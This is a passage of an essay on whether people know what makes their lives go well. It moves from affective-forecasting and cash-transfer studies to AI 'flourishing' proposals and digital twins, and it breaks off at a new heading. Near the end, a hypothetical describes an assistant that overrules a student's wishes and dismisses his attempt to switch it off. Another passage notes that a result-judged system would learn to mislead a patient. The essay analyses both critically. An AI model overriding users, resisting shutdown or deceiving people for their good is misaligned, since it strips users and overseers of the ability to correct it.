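Peasants also may not have been very free to leave before 1958. Officials had pressed most of them into cooperatives within about a year in 1955 and 1956, and many who tried to withdraw met strong resistance. If few could use the right to leave, losing it can't have changed much. An and colleagues also estimate that the loss mattered little. Lin has described how ending the right to leave could ruin a collective, but the evidence that this was the main cause of China's collapse in output is weak.

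### Who cannot leave

Children do not choose the community they grow up in and cannot easily leave it. The girls at Oneida had not meaningfully agreed to its sexual rules. A community can also limit what children can do as adults. In 1972 the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents, members of a strict Protestant group, to take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about age 14. Justice William Douglas objected that the Court had not asked what most of the children involved wanted. A boy who leaves school at 14 may legally leave the Amish at 18, but he will have fewer jobs to choose from.

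Adults can lose a great deal by leaving too. In 1970 the Supreme Court of Canada heard a case brought by several Hutterites, members of another Protestant group that shares all its property. Their colony in Manitoba had expelled them for joining a different church, and they wanted a share of what it owned. The Court held that they had no claim, because they had agreed to this condition when they joined. Enforcing such agreements protects the members who stay, but someone who changes his mind in middle age may have to start again with nothing. He may also lose his friends and family if they shun people who leave.

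People who leave can make life worse for those who remain. The economist Albert Hirschman pointed out in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the first to go are often the people who would have complained most effectively. Schneider found something similar in Tanzania, where villagers' departures weakened the protests. When skilled members leave a kibbutz, there is less income to support the old and the sick.

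The freedom to leave is also of little use to people with nowhere to go. A kibbutz member could move to a nearby city where people spoke her language, and many nineteenth-century Americans could find work or cheap land. The followers of the preacher Jim Jones had joined his church, the Peoples Temple, voluntarily in the United States. In the 1970s about a thousand of them moved to Jonestown, a remote settlement in Guyana, where Jones's staff held their passports, armed guards discouraged them from leaving, and the nearest authorities who might have helped them were too far away. More than 900 people died there in November 1978, about a third of them children, most after Jones ordered his followers to drink poison.

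## Whether people know best what makes their lives go well

The freedom to leave protects people only if they can tell that another life would suit them better. Judging this takes several kinds of knowledge, and people may be strong in some and weak in others. Defenders of local knowledge often assume that people can judge it, because nobody else lives their lives.

Suppose a woman in a small town is thinking of taking a better-paid job in the capital. She needs to know her circumstances, such as whether her mother can manage alone, and her tastes, such as whether she likes crowds. She also has to predict whether the move will satisfy her after the novelty has gone, and judge whether the money and status she hopes for are worth wanting.

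### What Mill claimed

In *On Liberty*, Mill argued that "the most ordinary man or woman has means of knowledge immeasurably surpassing" anyone else's when it comes to their own feelings and circumstances. He thought officials have to rely on general presumptions about people, which may be false and, even when true, may be applied to the wrong cases. He concluded that when the public interferes with purely personal conduct, it probably interferes wrongly and in the wrong place.

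Mill did not think people were always right about their circumstances. If a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, Mill would let an official pull him back, since the man does not want to fall into the river. He also made an exception for judgements about what is worth wanting. In his *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), he defended state support for education because "the uncultivated cannot be competent judges of cultivation". By his argument, then, the woman is an authority on her mother and on crowds, but not on whether status matters.

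Hayek's argument about prices has a similar limit, because prices reflect what people choose but not whether they were glad of it afterwards. A manufacturer who misjudges what customers want soon learns of his mistake by losing money. Someone who buys a house because she expects to love the garden gets no such signal, and her purchase raises house prices by the same amount whether she enjoys the garden or never goes outside.

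### Predicting future feelings

Psychologists call people's predictions of their own feelings affective forecasts. *Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel, Wilson and colleagues, 1998) compared these forecasts with the feelings people later reported, on a scale from 1 (not happy) to 7 (very happy).

| Event | Expected happiness | Reported happiness |
|---|---|---|
| Two months after a romantic break-up | 3.9 | 5.4 |
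| Up to five years after a university refused them a permanent post | 3.4 | 4.7 |
| A month after their candidate lost an election | 4.1 | 5.3 |

The break-up forecasts came from 194 students who had never had a relationship end, and the reports came from 36 others whose relationships had ended within the past two months. These groups may have differed, since people who dread a break-up may take more care to avoid one. The study of academics has the same weakness, and only seven people in it had recently missed out on a permanent post. The election study is better designed because it followed the same voters before and after George W. Bush won the 1994 election for governor of Texas. However, the researchers reached only 25 of the original 57 voters afterwards.

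Gilbert and colleagues think people recover quickly from disappointments partly because they explain them away without noticing. A month after the election, voters who had opposed Bush rated him more highly than before, which they had not expected. People also concentrate on the event they are imagining and forget how much else will occupy them. They predicted their reactions to good news more accurately. For example, single students expected to be about as happy with a partner as students with partners said they were.

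The psychologist Linda Levine thinks the wording of the questions exaggerates the error. In a typical study, researchers ask people to imagine an event and say how they will feel "in general" some time after it. In *Accuracy and Artifact* (2012), Levine, Lench and colleagues argue that many people take this to mean how they will feel when they think about the event, which they can predict quite well. Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that the critics had left out contrary studies and misclassified others.

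Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013), in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, ran an experiment that shows what the two sides disagree about. They asked people to predict how bad they would feel after reading an article about a child's death. The average forecast was 4.9 on a nine-point scale. People who had just read the article reported 4.3, which was not clearly different, but those who watched a neutral two-minute video after reading it reported 2.9. People apparently predicted their initial reaction well but not how soon their attention would move on.

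Both sides accept that people overestimate how much an event will change their general mood, and this is the error that matters most for someone deciding where to live or work. But she may not need an exact forecast to choose well. If she expects one job to make her much happier than another and it makes her only slightly happier, she has still chosen the right job.

In *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026) asked 209 people in Australia to predict each evening how they would feel the next day. On average, people overestimated their good feelings by only two or three points out of 100. When someone predicted a day 10 points better than usual, it turned out about 3 points better, so people were right about the direction but exaggerated the difference between days.

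### Misjudging the present

The philosopher Daniel Haybron argues in *The Pursuit of Unhappiness* (2008) that people can be wrong even about how happy they are now. He compares this to living with a noisy refrigerator. A person may no longer notice the whine, but realize when it stops that it has given her a headache. Haybron thinks stress and low-level anxiety can likewise spoil a person's mood for years while she tells everyone she is fine.

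People also misremember how they felt. Looking back over their week, participants in the Australian study rated their bad feelings at about 32 out of 100, but the ratings they had given at random moments during the week averaged about 24.

Researchers can't easily find out how common Haybron's kind of error is, because they mostly have to check one self-report against another. His argument also weakens the case against people's forecasts, because Gilbert and Wilson assumed that people's later reports were correct. If those reports are unreliable, the gap between expected and reported happiness may not measure a mistake in the forecast.

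### Letting a coin decide

The economist Steven Levitt tested people's choices instead of their predictions. In 2013 he opened a website where people who could not make up their minds could toss a virtual coin that told them whether to make a change. *Heads or Tails* (Levitt 2016) analyses 22,511 tosses, including 2,186 by people wondering whether to quit their jobs. Levitt surveyed people about their happiness before the toss and again two and six months later.

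Comparing people who changed with people who did not would prove little, because they differ in other ways. But chance alone decided who got heads. Levitt could therefore estimate the effect of a change by dividing one difference by another:

effect of changing = (average happiness after heads − average happiness after tails) ÷ (share who changed after heads − share who changed after tails)

For example, if people who got heads were 0.2 points happier and 10 percentage points more likely to change, each extra change would have added 2 points. This assumes that the coin affected happiness only through the decision.

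On important questions, such as leaving a job or a partner, about 56 percent of people followed the coin toss, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Levitt estimates that those who made a change because of the toss were happier six months later by about one standard deviation, a large effect. He found no clear effect after two months, or at either time for minor decisions such as dyeing one's hair. In the published version, Levitt (2021) adds that people whose toss came up in favor of change were also more satisfied with their decisions.

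The participants were mostly fans of Levitt's books and podcast, and tended to be young, male and well educated. Only 8,159 completed surveys came back after six months, and people who had followed the coin were somewhat more likely to reply. To justify what they had done, some may also have said they were happier. Even so, the result suggests that people torn over a big change are often too cautious.

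The coin toss improved these decisions even though it used no information about the people who made them. An outsider who knew only that hesitant people tend to wait too long could have given the same advice. But the result applies only to people so undecided that a coin could sway them, so it is not evidence about whether contented people should leave their jobs.

### Cash or food

If poor people misjudge their own needs, giving them food should help them more than giving them its value in money. The economist Jesse Cunha (2014) studied a Mexican programme that randomly assigned about 200 poor villages to get monthly boxes of food, a similar amount of cash, or nothing. Households given cash did not spend it on alcohol or tobacco, and they ended up with about as much food as households given boxes. The boxes changed which foods people ate, but Cunha found few differences in health. David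 Evans and Anna Popova (2017) reviewed 19 studies of cash programmes around the world and found that recipients generally spent no more on alcohol and tobacco, and sometimes spent less.

In northern Ecuador, the economist Melissa Hidrobo and colleagues (2014) compared cash, food and vouchers, each worth $40 a month. All three improved people's diets. Food increased calories the most, while vouchers increased variety the most. But each food transfer cost $11.46 to deliver, compared with $2.99 for cash, so the same budget could have helped more people if it had been given out as cash.

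These results are evidence that people know their own circumstances. A mother knows whether her family is short of beans or school shoes this month, which a ministry packing identical boxes does not know. The results are weaker evidence that people know what will satisfy them, since researchers mostly measured diets and spending.

People sometimes fail to buy things that would do them a lot of good. When Jessica Cohen and Pascaline Dupas (2010) offered mosquito nets to pregnant women at Kenyan clinics, raising the price from zero to about 60 US cents reduced the share who took one by 60 percentage points. Some women may not have had the money, and nets also protect neighbours, which gives a government another reason to pay for them. But an official doesn't need local knowledge to know that nets prevent malaria, and people can still refuse a free net.

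### Who counts as poor

*Targeting the Poor* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment in Indonesia that compared what neighbours know with what a government can measure. It took place in 640 small neighbourhoods where the government was giving about $3 to each poor household. In a third of them, officials used a formula that estimated each family's spending from things they could observe, such as the floor, the roof and whether the family owned a motorcycle. In another third, residents met and ranked everyone from richest to poorest. The rest combined the two methods.

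The formula misclassified 30 percent of households relative to a poverty line of about $2 a day per person. The meetings misclassified about 3 percentage points more, mostly people close to the line. They did at least as well at finding the very poorest, and they led to 60 percent fewer complaints. Local leaders did not steer the money to their relatives, who were less likely to get it through the meetings than through the formula. The sum was small, though, and a larger one might have tempted the leaders more.

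Alatas and colleagues think the residents mainly had a different idea of poverty. For example, residents ranked a widow as poorer than other people who spent the same amount, perhaps because she had less chance of earning more. Their rankings also contained information about families' spending that the formula had missed. Tiredness caused some mistakes, since the meetings were most accurate for the first few households.

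The researchers also asked people to place themselves on a six-step ladder from poorest to richest. These self-ratings correlated more closely with the neighbours' rankings (0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement) than with measured spending (0.26). So if the aim is to help people who feel poor, the meetings were more accurate than the formula. The results also show that neighbours can know a good deal about how someone is doing without being told, although Mill's argument might suggest that such knowledge is private.

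### When the planner is also wrong

People's mistakes justify overruling them only if whoever takes over would make fewer or less harmful ones. Outsiders make many of the same errors and have less chance to correct them. Someone who wrongly dreads an event may live through it and learn otherwise, while an observer can only imagine it (Barkan, 2024, *Self vs. Other in Affective Forecasting*). Barkan cites research in which students in the American Midwest expected Californians to be much happier because of the weather, though the two groups reported similar well-being. She also cites a study finding that people overestimate how long others will suffer after a misfortune, but less so for people they know well.

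Officials and charities may therefore spend money on the wrong problems. Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025) suggests that officials and charities probably do too little about chronic pain and mental illness, because healthy people find these conditions hard to imagine and those who have them do not easily get used to them. It recommends asking people how they feel instead of guessing. A planner who follows this sensible advice still depends on people knowing their own feelings.

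A planner with a sound general rule can still do worse by imposing it than by telling people about it. Suppose 100 people are unsure whether to leave their jobs, and 70 of them would be happier if they left. Without guidance, 60 of the 100 choose correctly. An order for everyone to leave would be right for 70. If an adviser instead explained that hesitant people usually wait too long, and 55 of the 70 then left while 25 of the other 30 saw why the advice did not fit them and stayed, 80 people would have chosen correctly. With different numbers, the order could do better than the advice, especially if most people ignored the advice.

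Kymlicka argues that people must see the value of their lives for themselves. If he is right, even a planner who chose correctly for everyone might do them less good than their own choices would. A daughter whose parents force her into medicine may become an excellent doctor and still feel that she is living someone else's life. People's own views matter much less for health, since a mosquito net protects someone sleeping under it even if he thinks it is useless.

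### What an outsider can learn

Knowledge of people's circumstances is the most local kind, but people can usually describe them. A woman can tell an adviser that her mother is ill, and so could a neighbour. Officials still have difficulty learning such things, because circumstances keep changing and people hide information that officials might use against them, as Soviet peasants hid their grain.

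Tastes can be hard to describe. A person may not know whether she likes living among crowds until she has tried it, and even then she may be unable to say why. An outsider can learn something about her tastes from what she chooses, but only if she has real choices. What Chinese villagers ate in the communal mess halls didn't show what they liked, because they couldn't choose the food.

Knowledge of what will satisfy people is much more general. Researchers can discover that people recover from most disappointments faster than they expect, and anyone can pass this on. The most useful advice often comes from people who have already made the same choice. In a 2009 experiment by Gilbert, Wilson and two colleagues, women predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute date with a man. Those who saw only another woman's rating of her date with him made errors about half as large as those who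 saw his photograph and profile. But a stranger's experience is a poor guide for people with unusual tastes, and they are more likely than an official to know that their tastes are unusual.

A person usually knows the details of her own life better than others do, but she has no comparable advantage in judging what is worth wanting. If companionship matters more than status, that is as true for her as for many other people, and a friend or a philosopher may see it before she does. They can give her their reasons, and she can accept or dispute them. But even if they convince her, they can't tell her whether to take a particular job without knowing where her friends live and whose company she enjoys.

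## Whether an AI that promotes flourishing would repeat the pattern

Some researchers want AI systems to be advisers that help people see what is worth wanting and act on it. More than a billion people already use AI systems directly each month. Many of these systems are chatbots based on language models, which are programs that learn to write from enormous amounts of text. Besides answering requests, a perfectionist AI would try to move people towards a conception of a good life. There is very little evidence yet about how such a system would affect people over several years, so for now the proposals have to be judged partly by comparison with older projects.

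### Three proposals

Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues make the broadest proposal in *Positive Alignment* (2026). They want AI systems to actively support flourishing, as a good doctor promotes health but leaves the final choice to the patient. The group includes researchers at Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, who give their own views, not their employers'. They argue that most research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) only tries to prevent harm, much as psychology once concentrated on illness. An AI system could avoid every harm on a list and still flatter its users or waste their time.

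Some proponents of AI that promotes flourishing recognize that it could become paternalistic, so they distinguish "consented guidance" from "technocratic imposition". In consented guidance, a user asks the system to help her act on her own higher goals, such as finishing a degree when she would rather watch videos. In technocratic imposition, someone else chooses the goals. These proponents also want many centres of oversight. For example, a parent could buy a set of values for a homeschooling assistant from an educational charity, and an online community could decide how strict its own assistants should be.

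VanderWeele and Teubner (2026), in *Flourishing Considerations for AI*, are more specific about the goals. They measure flourishing with twelve questions, two each on happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security, and they want developers to train chatbots to direct people towards these things. Chatbots would often send users back to friends, teachers or priests, and after a certain time would ask users whether they might be better off doing something else. VanderWeele and Teubner also want companies to stop developing most or all companion chatbots. They accept that these products may relieve loneliness for a while, but think the products probably make people worse at real relationships. One study they cite found that 72 percent of American teenagers had tried an AI companion.

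In *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) object to training AI systems on the answers people rate most highly, because people tend to reward agreement and confident mistakes. They propose a minimum standard that no user or culture could lower: a system should aim at competence, within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Systems that meet this standard could serve people with very different values. Because competence means achieving the user's own goal, this proposal is much less prescriptive than the other two about how people should live.

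### What developers' rules say

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the rules Anthropic wants its model Claude to follow. It tells Claude to consider users' "long-term flourishing" but "without being paternalistic or dishonest", and to respect a user's "right to make decisions about things within their own life". If a programmer wants a fault fixed in a way that Claude thinks is wrong, Claude should say so and then try to fix it the way the programmer wants. The document explains that Anthropic does not mean "a fixed set of 'correct' values" when it refers to good values.

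In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec, its rules for its models, around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as "strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves". In March, OpenAI had said that benefiting humanity was the company's own goal, which it did not want its models to pursue autonomously. In 2025, it said that models should avoid "steering users with an agenda" on contested subjects and be willing to explore any topic from any perspective. Mowshowitz finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice (*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026).

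Anthropic and OpenAI both promise to respect autonomy, but only Anthropic explicitly asks its model to weigh a user's long-term flourishing against what she wants now. The companies' rules are also weaker evidence than their models' behaviour, and Askell and colleagues admit that Claude may not always follow them. Mowshowitz complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers and so do not show what a model should do in difficult cases. A conflict between what a user wants and what seems good for her is one of those difficult cases.

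### Simplifying a good life

The first of Scott's conditions for disaster is that officials simplify a society so that they can see and manage it. A developer who wants an AI system to improve people's lives also has to simplify, because training and testing the system require some measure of whether lives are going better.

Suppose a woman leaves her job to look after her sick mother and rates her life out of 10 in each of VanderWeele and Teubner's six areas before and after. The scores are invented.

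| Area | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 7 | 5 |
| Health | 8 | 7 |
| Meaning | 6 | 9 |
| Character | 7 | 8 |
| Relationships | 7 | 8 |
| Financial security | 8 | 4 |
| Total | 43 | 41 |

An AI system trained to raise the total would advise her to keep the job. If its developers had counted meaning twice, leaving would raise the total from 49 to 50, and the system would advise her to leave. Whoever chooses the weights therefore ranks these goods for her, although Berlin would say there is no common scale for ranking them.

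VanderWeele and Teubner say that such measures will always be imperfect. Among other uses, they suggest randomized trials to test whether a product helps or harms people. This is fairly safe because researchers can notice what the twelve questions miss. Training a chatbot to raise the scores is riskier because it might learn to change how people answer the questions without improving their lives. The German foresters' tables similarly did little damage until the foresters began remaking the forest to match them.

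A language model does not always have to reduce a person to a few numbers, since she can explain her situation in her own words. In Programmable Mutter's *High Modernism made our world*, Henry Farrell suggests that language models offer neither metis nor knowledge that people can set out as rules. He leaves open whether they will ease or worsen the problems Scott described.

### Who claims to know what is good

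Laukkonen and colleagues are much less confident than the high modernists were. They write that people often misjudge what will make them better off, that cultures disagree about flourishing, and that AI systems should show their uncertainty. VanderWeele and Teubner claim only that people almost everywhere value their six areas of flourishing, which leaves open how to choose between them. They are more confident about companion chatbots, where they want to remove an option from everyone because of harms they call likely.

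Kazeev and Phan sound the most like high modernists, because they argue that evolution shaped human values for survival in small groups and that these values often damage large modern societies. Yet their fixed floor would leave most decisions about how to live to the user, so a low opinion of human judgement does not have to lead to an intrusive system.

Developers who claim no authority over the good still have to choose how a model behaves by default. Lawfare calls Anthropic's constitution "aggressively 'WEIRD'" (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) because it treats the autonomous individual as the basic unit of moral concern. If a young woman's family believes she should put her parents' wishes first, a chatbot that tells her the decision is hers alone sides against her family. Like Raz, a developer who relies on the ideal of autonomy is judging what a good life contains.

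### What power the system has

The comparison is weakest on Scott's third condition, an authoritarian state. A chatbot cannot burn down a house, seize grain or close a border. But companies can influence people in ways that are hard to see. In *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, Farrell and Fourcade (2023) compare this influence with that of Scott's bureaucracies. They use the term "high-tech modernism" for organizing social, economic and political life with machine-learning algorithms. Like officials with a census, these algorithms sort people into categories, but the categories are much narrower and change as people's behaviour changes. Netflix, for instance, divides its viewers into more than two thousand groups.

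Lending in the United States shows how judging people individually can make decisions harder to contest. Until the 1970s, lenders routinely judged people by race, sex or marital status, and refused loans in whole black neighbourhoods, a pattern anyone could see on a map. After the law banned such discrimination, lenders began to score each borrower separately, and machine learning later let them use clues as weak as the average battery level of someone's phone. Residents can organize against a line on a map, but a person with a low score may not know why she has it or who else is in the same position.

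Farrell and Fourcade also find that high modernists justified themselves by claiming to know better than ordinary people, while technology companies say that their algorithms reflect what people want. In fact, the companies choose what the algorithms maximize, such as time spent scrolling. A perfectionist AI could combine the high modernists' claim to know better with the companies' hidden methods.

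The system's power would grow if people had to use it to get something else they needed. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, points out that automated systems already filter applicants and sort claims. If a welfare office paid only claimants who followed an AI system's plan for their lives, it would be using payments the way Stalin used tractors, which he reserved for collective farms. Governments can also dictate an AI system's values directly. Laukkonen and colleagues report that Chinese law requires generative AI to conform to the Communist Party's "core socialist values."

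### Who could resist

Scott's last condition is a civil society too weak to resist. In a democracy, journalists, courts and rival companies can challenge a developer once someone notices a problem. Tanzanian villagers knew when lorries had come to move them, but a user whose assistant gradually stops mentioning certain careers or friends might never find out.

Abiri's main concern is what gives private companies the right to make rules for the public. A company can make its decisions less arbitrary by writing clear rules, hearing appeals and appointing outside reviewers, but these steps do not establish its right to make those decisions. Abiri thinks people could accept such rules more easily if institutions they already recognized helped write them, and if anyone affected could understand the reasons and get an impartial review.

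AI companies have begun to consult the public. Laukkonen and colleagues describe a project with Anthropic in which about a thousand people helped write principles for a language model. The resulting model was less biased and did equally well on standard tests. OpenAI surveyed more than a thousand people and changed some of its rules where their views differed from its own. It rejected other suggestions as too risky, perhaps rightly. But the people it surveyed could only advise it, whereas American voters could end Prohibition.

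### When guidance becomes overruling

Berlin feared people who claim to know what someone's higher self wants. An AI system that remembers years of conversations would have more evidence for such a claim than any official had.

Suppose a student tells his assistant in September to keep him working for his exams, and in May he asks it to book a weekend away. It could remind him of the exams and then book the trip. It could also refuse, if he had told it to refuse such requests and could cancel that instruction, perhaps after waiting a day. In both cases he has decided which wish should take priority. But if he never told it to refuse, and it does so because it infers from his messages that he really wants to study, it overrules him. If it also dismisses his attempt to switch it off as a passing impulse, nothing he says can count as evidence against its view of him. This is the last step in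 Berlin's account, where coercion passes for what the person truly wants.

The most important question is whether a user can reject the system's account of his higher goals. Laukkonen and colleagues are not entirely clear on this. They would let a system resist short-term wishes that conflict with a user's *stated* long-term goals. They also describe memory systems that put his long-term projects ahead of his impulsive requests, and the system would presumably have to decide which requests are impulsive. They ask when a system may resist someone for the sake of goals he has only implied, but do not answer.

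An older proposal leaves people even less room to object. In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that a future superintelligence should follow humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", which he described as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and were closer to the people we want to be. Nobody alive could authoritatively reject the result, because the wish belongs to imaginary, improved versions of ourselves. To limit this problem, careful versions of the idea would have the system act cautiously when it is unsure of the wish. Laukkonen and colleagues do not assume that everyone's improved wishes would be compatible.

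Lying to users for their own good also takes away their chance to object. Kazeev and Phan describe a patient who is more likely to keep taking a medicine if she has too much confidence in it. If developers judged a system only by results, it would learn to mislead her. Kazeev and Phan therefore rule out such lies, however much good they do, but still let a system choose what to emphasize and when to mention it. An honest assistant could therefore still influence her greatly by choosing which true things to tell her first.

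### The case for a patchwork

Other researchers think it is a mistake to look for one set of values to give AI systems. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) reject the "Axiom of Rational Convergence", their name for the assumption that rational people with enough time and information, and free from bias and coercion, would eventually agree on a single ethics. This assumption resembles the value monism that Berlin attacked. Leibo and colleagues warn that trying to build one correct vision into AI risks becoming coercive, because it treats everyone who disagrees as mistaken.

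"Societal and Technological Progress as Sewing an Ever-Growing, Ever-Changing, Polychrome Quilt" favours the question "How can we live together?" It argues that courts, legislatures, traffic laws and habits of compromise hold societies together even when people's values conflict. It also applies to AI the philosopher Richard Rorty's comparison of moral progress to sewing a large quilt of many colours. On this view, AI systems should take account of their surroundings, let communities shape the rules, keep adapting to feedback, and answer to several overlapping authorities. For example, a mildly offensive joke may suit an assistant for comedy writers but not one that handles technical support.

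This approach protects communities from a single national or global pattern, but it gives less protection to the people inside them. Parents who control a homeschooling assistant could use it to hide other ways of life from their children, who did not choose the community and cannot easily leave. Leibo and colleagues accept wider legal and safety limits, so their answer depends largely on who sets those limits.

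They also weaken their case by treating standards of evidence as norms that vary between cultures, like any others. Soviet villagers had no grain, whatever standard an official used. People need to be able to say that a plan is failing by its own measure, and Kazeev and Phan's minimum standard of accuracy and honesty would help them say it. A developer could adopt that minimum and still let communities disagree about how to live.

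Laukkonen and colleagues share much of this outlook, but they go too far in claiming that any central attempt to define the good life "inevitably collapses into paternalism or authoritarianism". Britain lengthened schooling partly because of a central judgement about what is good for children, and this did not lead to authoritarian rule. The danger is greater when one authority sets a detailed pattern and people cannot refuse it.

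### Advice that people can refuse

Chatbots usually advise people rather than command them, and a dissatisfied user can ignore the advice or try another product. As in the voluntary communes, being able to leave should limit the damage from a mistaken ideal. Bad advice can still do serious harm, but individuals can reject it, an option that villagers facing compulsory resettlement did not have.

Switching products helps less if they all give similar advice. Laukkonen and colleagues cite research showing that language models differ from one another much less than people do, and that they tend to over-represent Western, liberal and educated views. Alignment training can narrow their range of answers further. Users may also become attached to a system; a lonely teenager may find it hard to give up a companion that remembers her secrets, even if another is free. And people may stop treating a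 system's answers as advice if it always sounds certain.

Both protections would weaken if AI systems did most of the work, though this is a more distant possibility. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments and economies have served people's interests partly because they needed people's work and cooperation. Even harsh regimes depended on their subjects, so Soviet peasants could resist by working slowly and Tanzanian villagers by drifting away from the new settlements. Such resistance would matter much less if AI systems could replace the people resisting.

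Kulveit and colleagues expect that a state living on taxes from AI profits would have little reason to give its citizens a say. Angola's government was in a similar position with its offshore oil, and it mostly neglected its people rather than trying to remake them. A ruler with a stronger idea of how people should live could use AI to pursue it, and might continue long after citizens had stopped cooperating. This forecast concerns AI systems much more capable and widespread than today's chatbots, which most users are still free to stop using.

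## Whether tailoring AI to each person avoids the pattern

The Soviet, Chinese and Tanzanian governments put millions of people on the same kind of farm or in the same kind of village, partly because officials could not have designed a separate one for each family. An AI assistant can treat every user differently. If each user tells it her circumstances and aims, its developer doesn't need to plan for a standard citizen. This might correct two faults of the old projects, because the system would have the local knowledge that planners lacked and would help each person live by her own idea of a good life.

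### Machines that absorb local knowledge

Hayek thought no central office could collect the knowledge scattered among millions of people. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens this claim because computers can process far more information than any official. They add that machine learning can capture some tacit knowledge by finding patterns in what skilled people do, so nobody has to put the skill into words. A local shopkeeper once knew better than a distant executive which customer was loyal to peppermint ice cream, but Walmart can now find such preferences in its sales records.

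Their model can describe a chain of N cafés, of which headquarters can coordinate K. Coordination multiplies the return on a manager's extra effort by λ, and α is the fraction of that return she could get without headquarters. As long as only managers can hold the local knowledge, the chain produces more if they own their cafés. Once AI can transfer that knowledge, central ownership produces more whenever

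λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

Suppose there are 100 cafés and α is 0.2. If headquarters can coordinate 50 of them, this condition requires λ to exceed about 2.4. If AI allows it to coordinate all 100, λ need only exceed 1.2.

This is awkward support for personalization, because the knowledge that lets an assistant adapt to one person would also help a headquarters decide for them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to make economic decisions more centralized, though they accept that machines may always struggle to learn unusual preferences. Acemoglu (2023) is more doubtful, citing Hayek's remark that such knowledge "by its nature cannot enter into statistics".

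However, language models may not need statistics. *Meaning Is Not A Metric* (Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues, 2025) extends Scott's account of legibility from states to companies. A music service can count how often someone plays a song, but it can't tell whether they play it while working or with friends. Kommers and colleagues think language models could handle large numbers of "thick descriptions", the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's term for accounts that include the context giving an action its meaning. An institution could then learn about people without first reducing them to comparable numbers.

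Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, add that records of people's choices mix their values with addictions, fads and social pressure. They want AI systems to represent why something matters to a person. An assistant asked about health might then learn that its user wants vitality and joy, not simply the longest possible life. They believe this can be done without imposing one vision of flourishing, but concede that the approach is still mostly theoretical.

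### How well models know individuals

Researchers have tested what AI systems can learn about a person by building "digital twins", language models given someone's past answers and asked to answer new questions as that person would. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran 19 studies with 164 outcomes, such as how likely someone was to apply for a particular job. They compared twins given a person's answers to more than 500 questions with models given less information about the person.

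| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and it answered at random | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 facts such as age, income and party | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy is 1 minus the average error as a fraction of the scale. The correlation measures how well a model predicts which people will give higher answers, and even the full twins scored poorly on it.

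The two measures differ because a model can be fairly accurate without knowing anything about a person. Suppose people rate big parties at 6 out of 10 on average, but Ana gives them 9 and Ben gives them 3. A model that predicts 6 for everyone is off by only 3 points for each of them, but it would give them the same advice. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) found that predicting the average answer beat the language models in all four datasets. Most of the variation around the average was stable, since people tended to differ from it in the same way when they answered again about four weeks later. But the models recovered only about a tenth of people's stable reactions to particular questions, such as liking jazz more than most people do while disliking cilantro. Newer models and longer descriptions of each person helped little.

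Other results are more encouraging. According to *Identity from the Outside* (2026), Joon Sung Park and colleagues built agents from two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans. The agents reproduced people's survey answers 85 percent as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Agents given only demographic facts reached about 70 percent. In *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 591 people who each did several decision tasks, and found that a person's choices in one task helped predict their choices in another. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a model on a much larger collection of questionnaires, writing and experiments. Its average accuracy in predicting individuals was 0.504, against 0.393 to 0.418 for leading general-purpose models.

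Accuracy figures like these can still come partly from predicting what most people say. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) gives the same warning about personality tests. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) tested language models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, and the best of them only matched a statistical model fitted to other people's answers.

Better prediction is probably possible. Ahn and colleagues gave a simple statistical method the same personal records as the language model, plus other people's answers to the new questions, and it explained two to three times as much of the individual variation. A company with millions of users would have similar comparison data. An assistant can also ask its user what she meant, which a twin in these studies could not do. For now, though, personalized advice is likely to be least reliable for people with unusual tastes, whom a standard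 plan also served worst.

### Who designs the profile

However much an AI system learns about a person, someone still decides what goes into its model of them. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) calls every digital twin "by design a lossy representation", because no set of inputs captures a whole person. Edelman and colleagues point out that even asking people about their values requires a theory of values. To find out whether a man values integrity, a designer might ask whether he would tell a hurtful truth or keep a promise under pressure. She has to know what integrity is to choose those questions, and his profile may omit values she didn't think of.

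Kommers and colleagues warn that their own proposal could make standardization harder to see without removing it. Peng's digital twins show how this might happen. Their answers were no more accurate than those of models given 14 demographic facts, which suggests that the twins relied heavily on stereotypes. A woman who trusts an assistant because it has read her diary may be getting the advice it would give most women of her age and income.

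An assistant's profile simplifies the user, but friends and doctors simplify people too, and a user can correct an assistant more easily than a peasant could correct a land register. This defence is good if the user can read her profile in plain words and her corrections change what the system does, but weak if the profile consists of thousands of numbers or the system treats her corrections as more evidence about her mood.

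### Whether users become more alike

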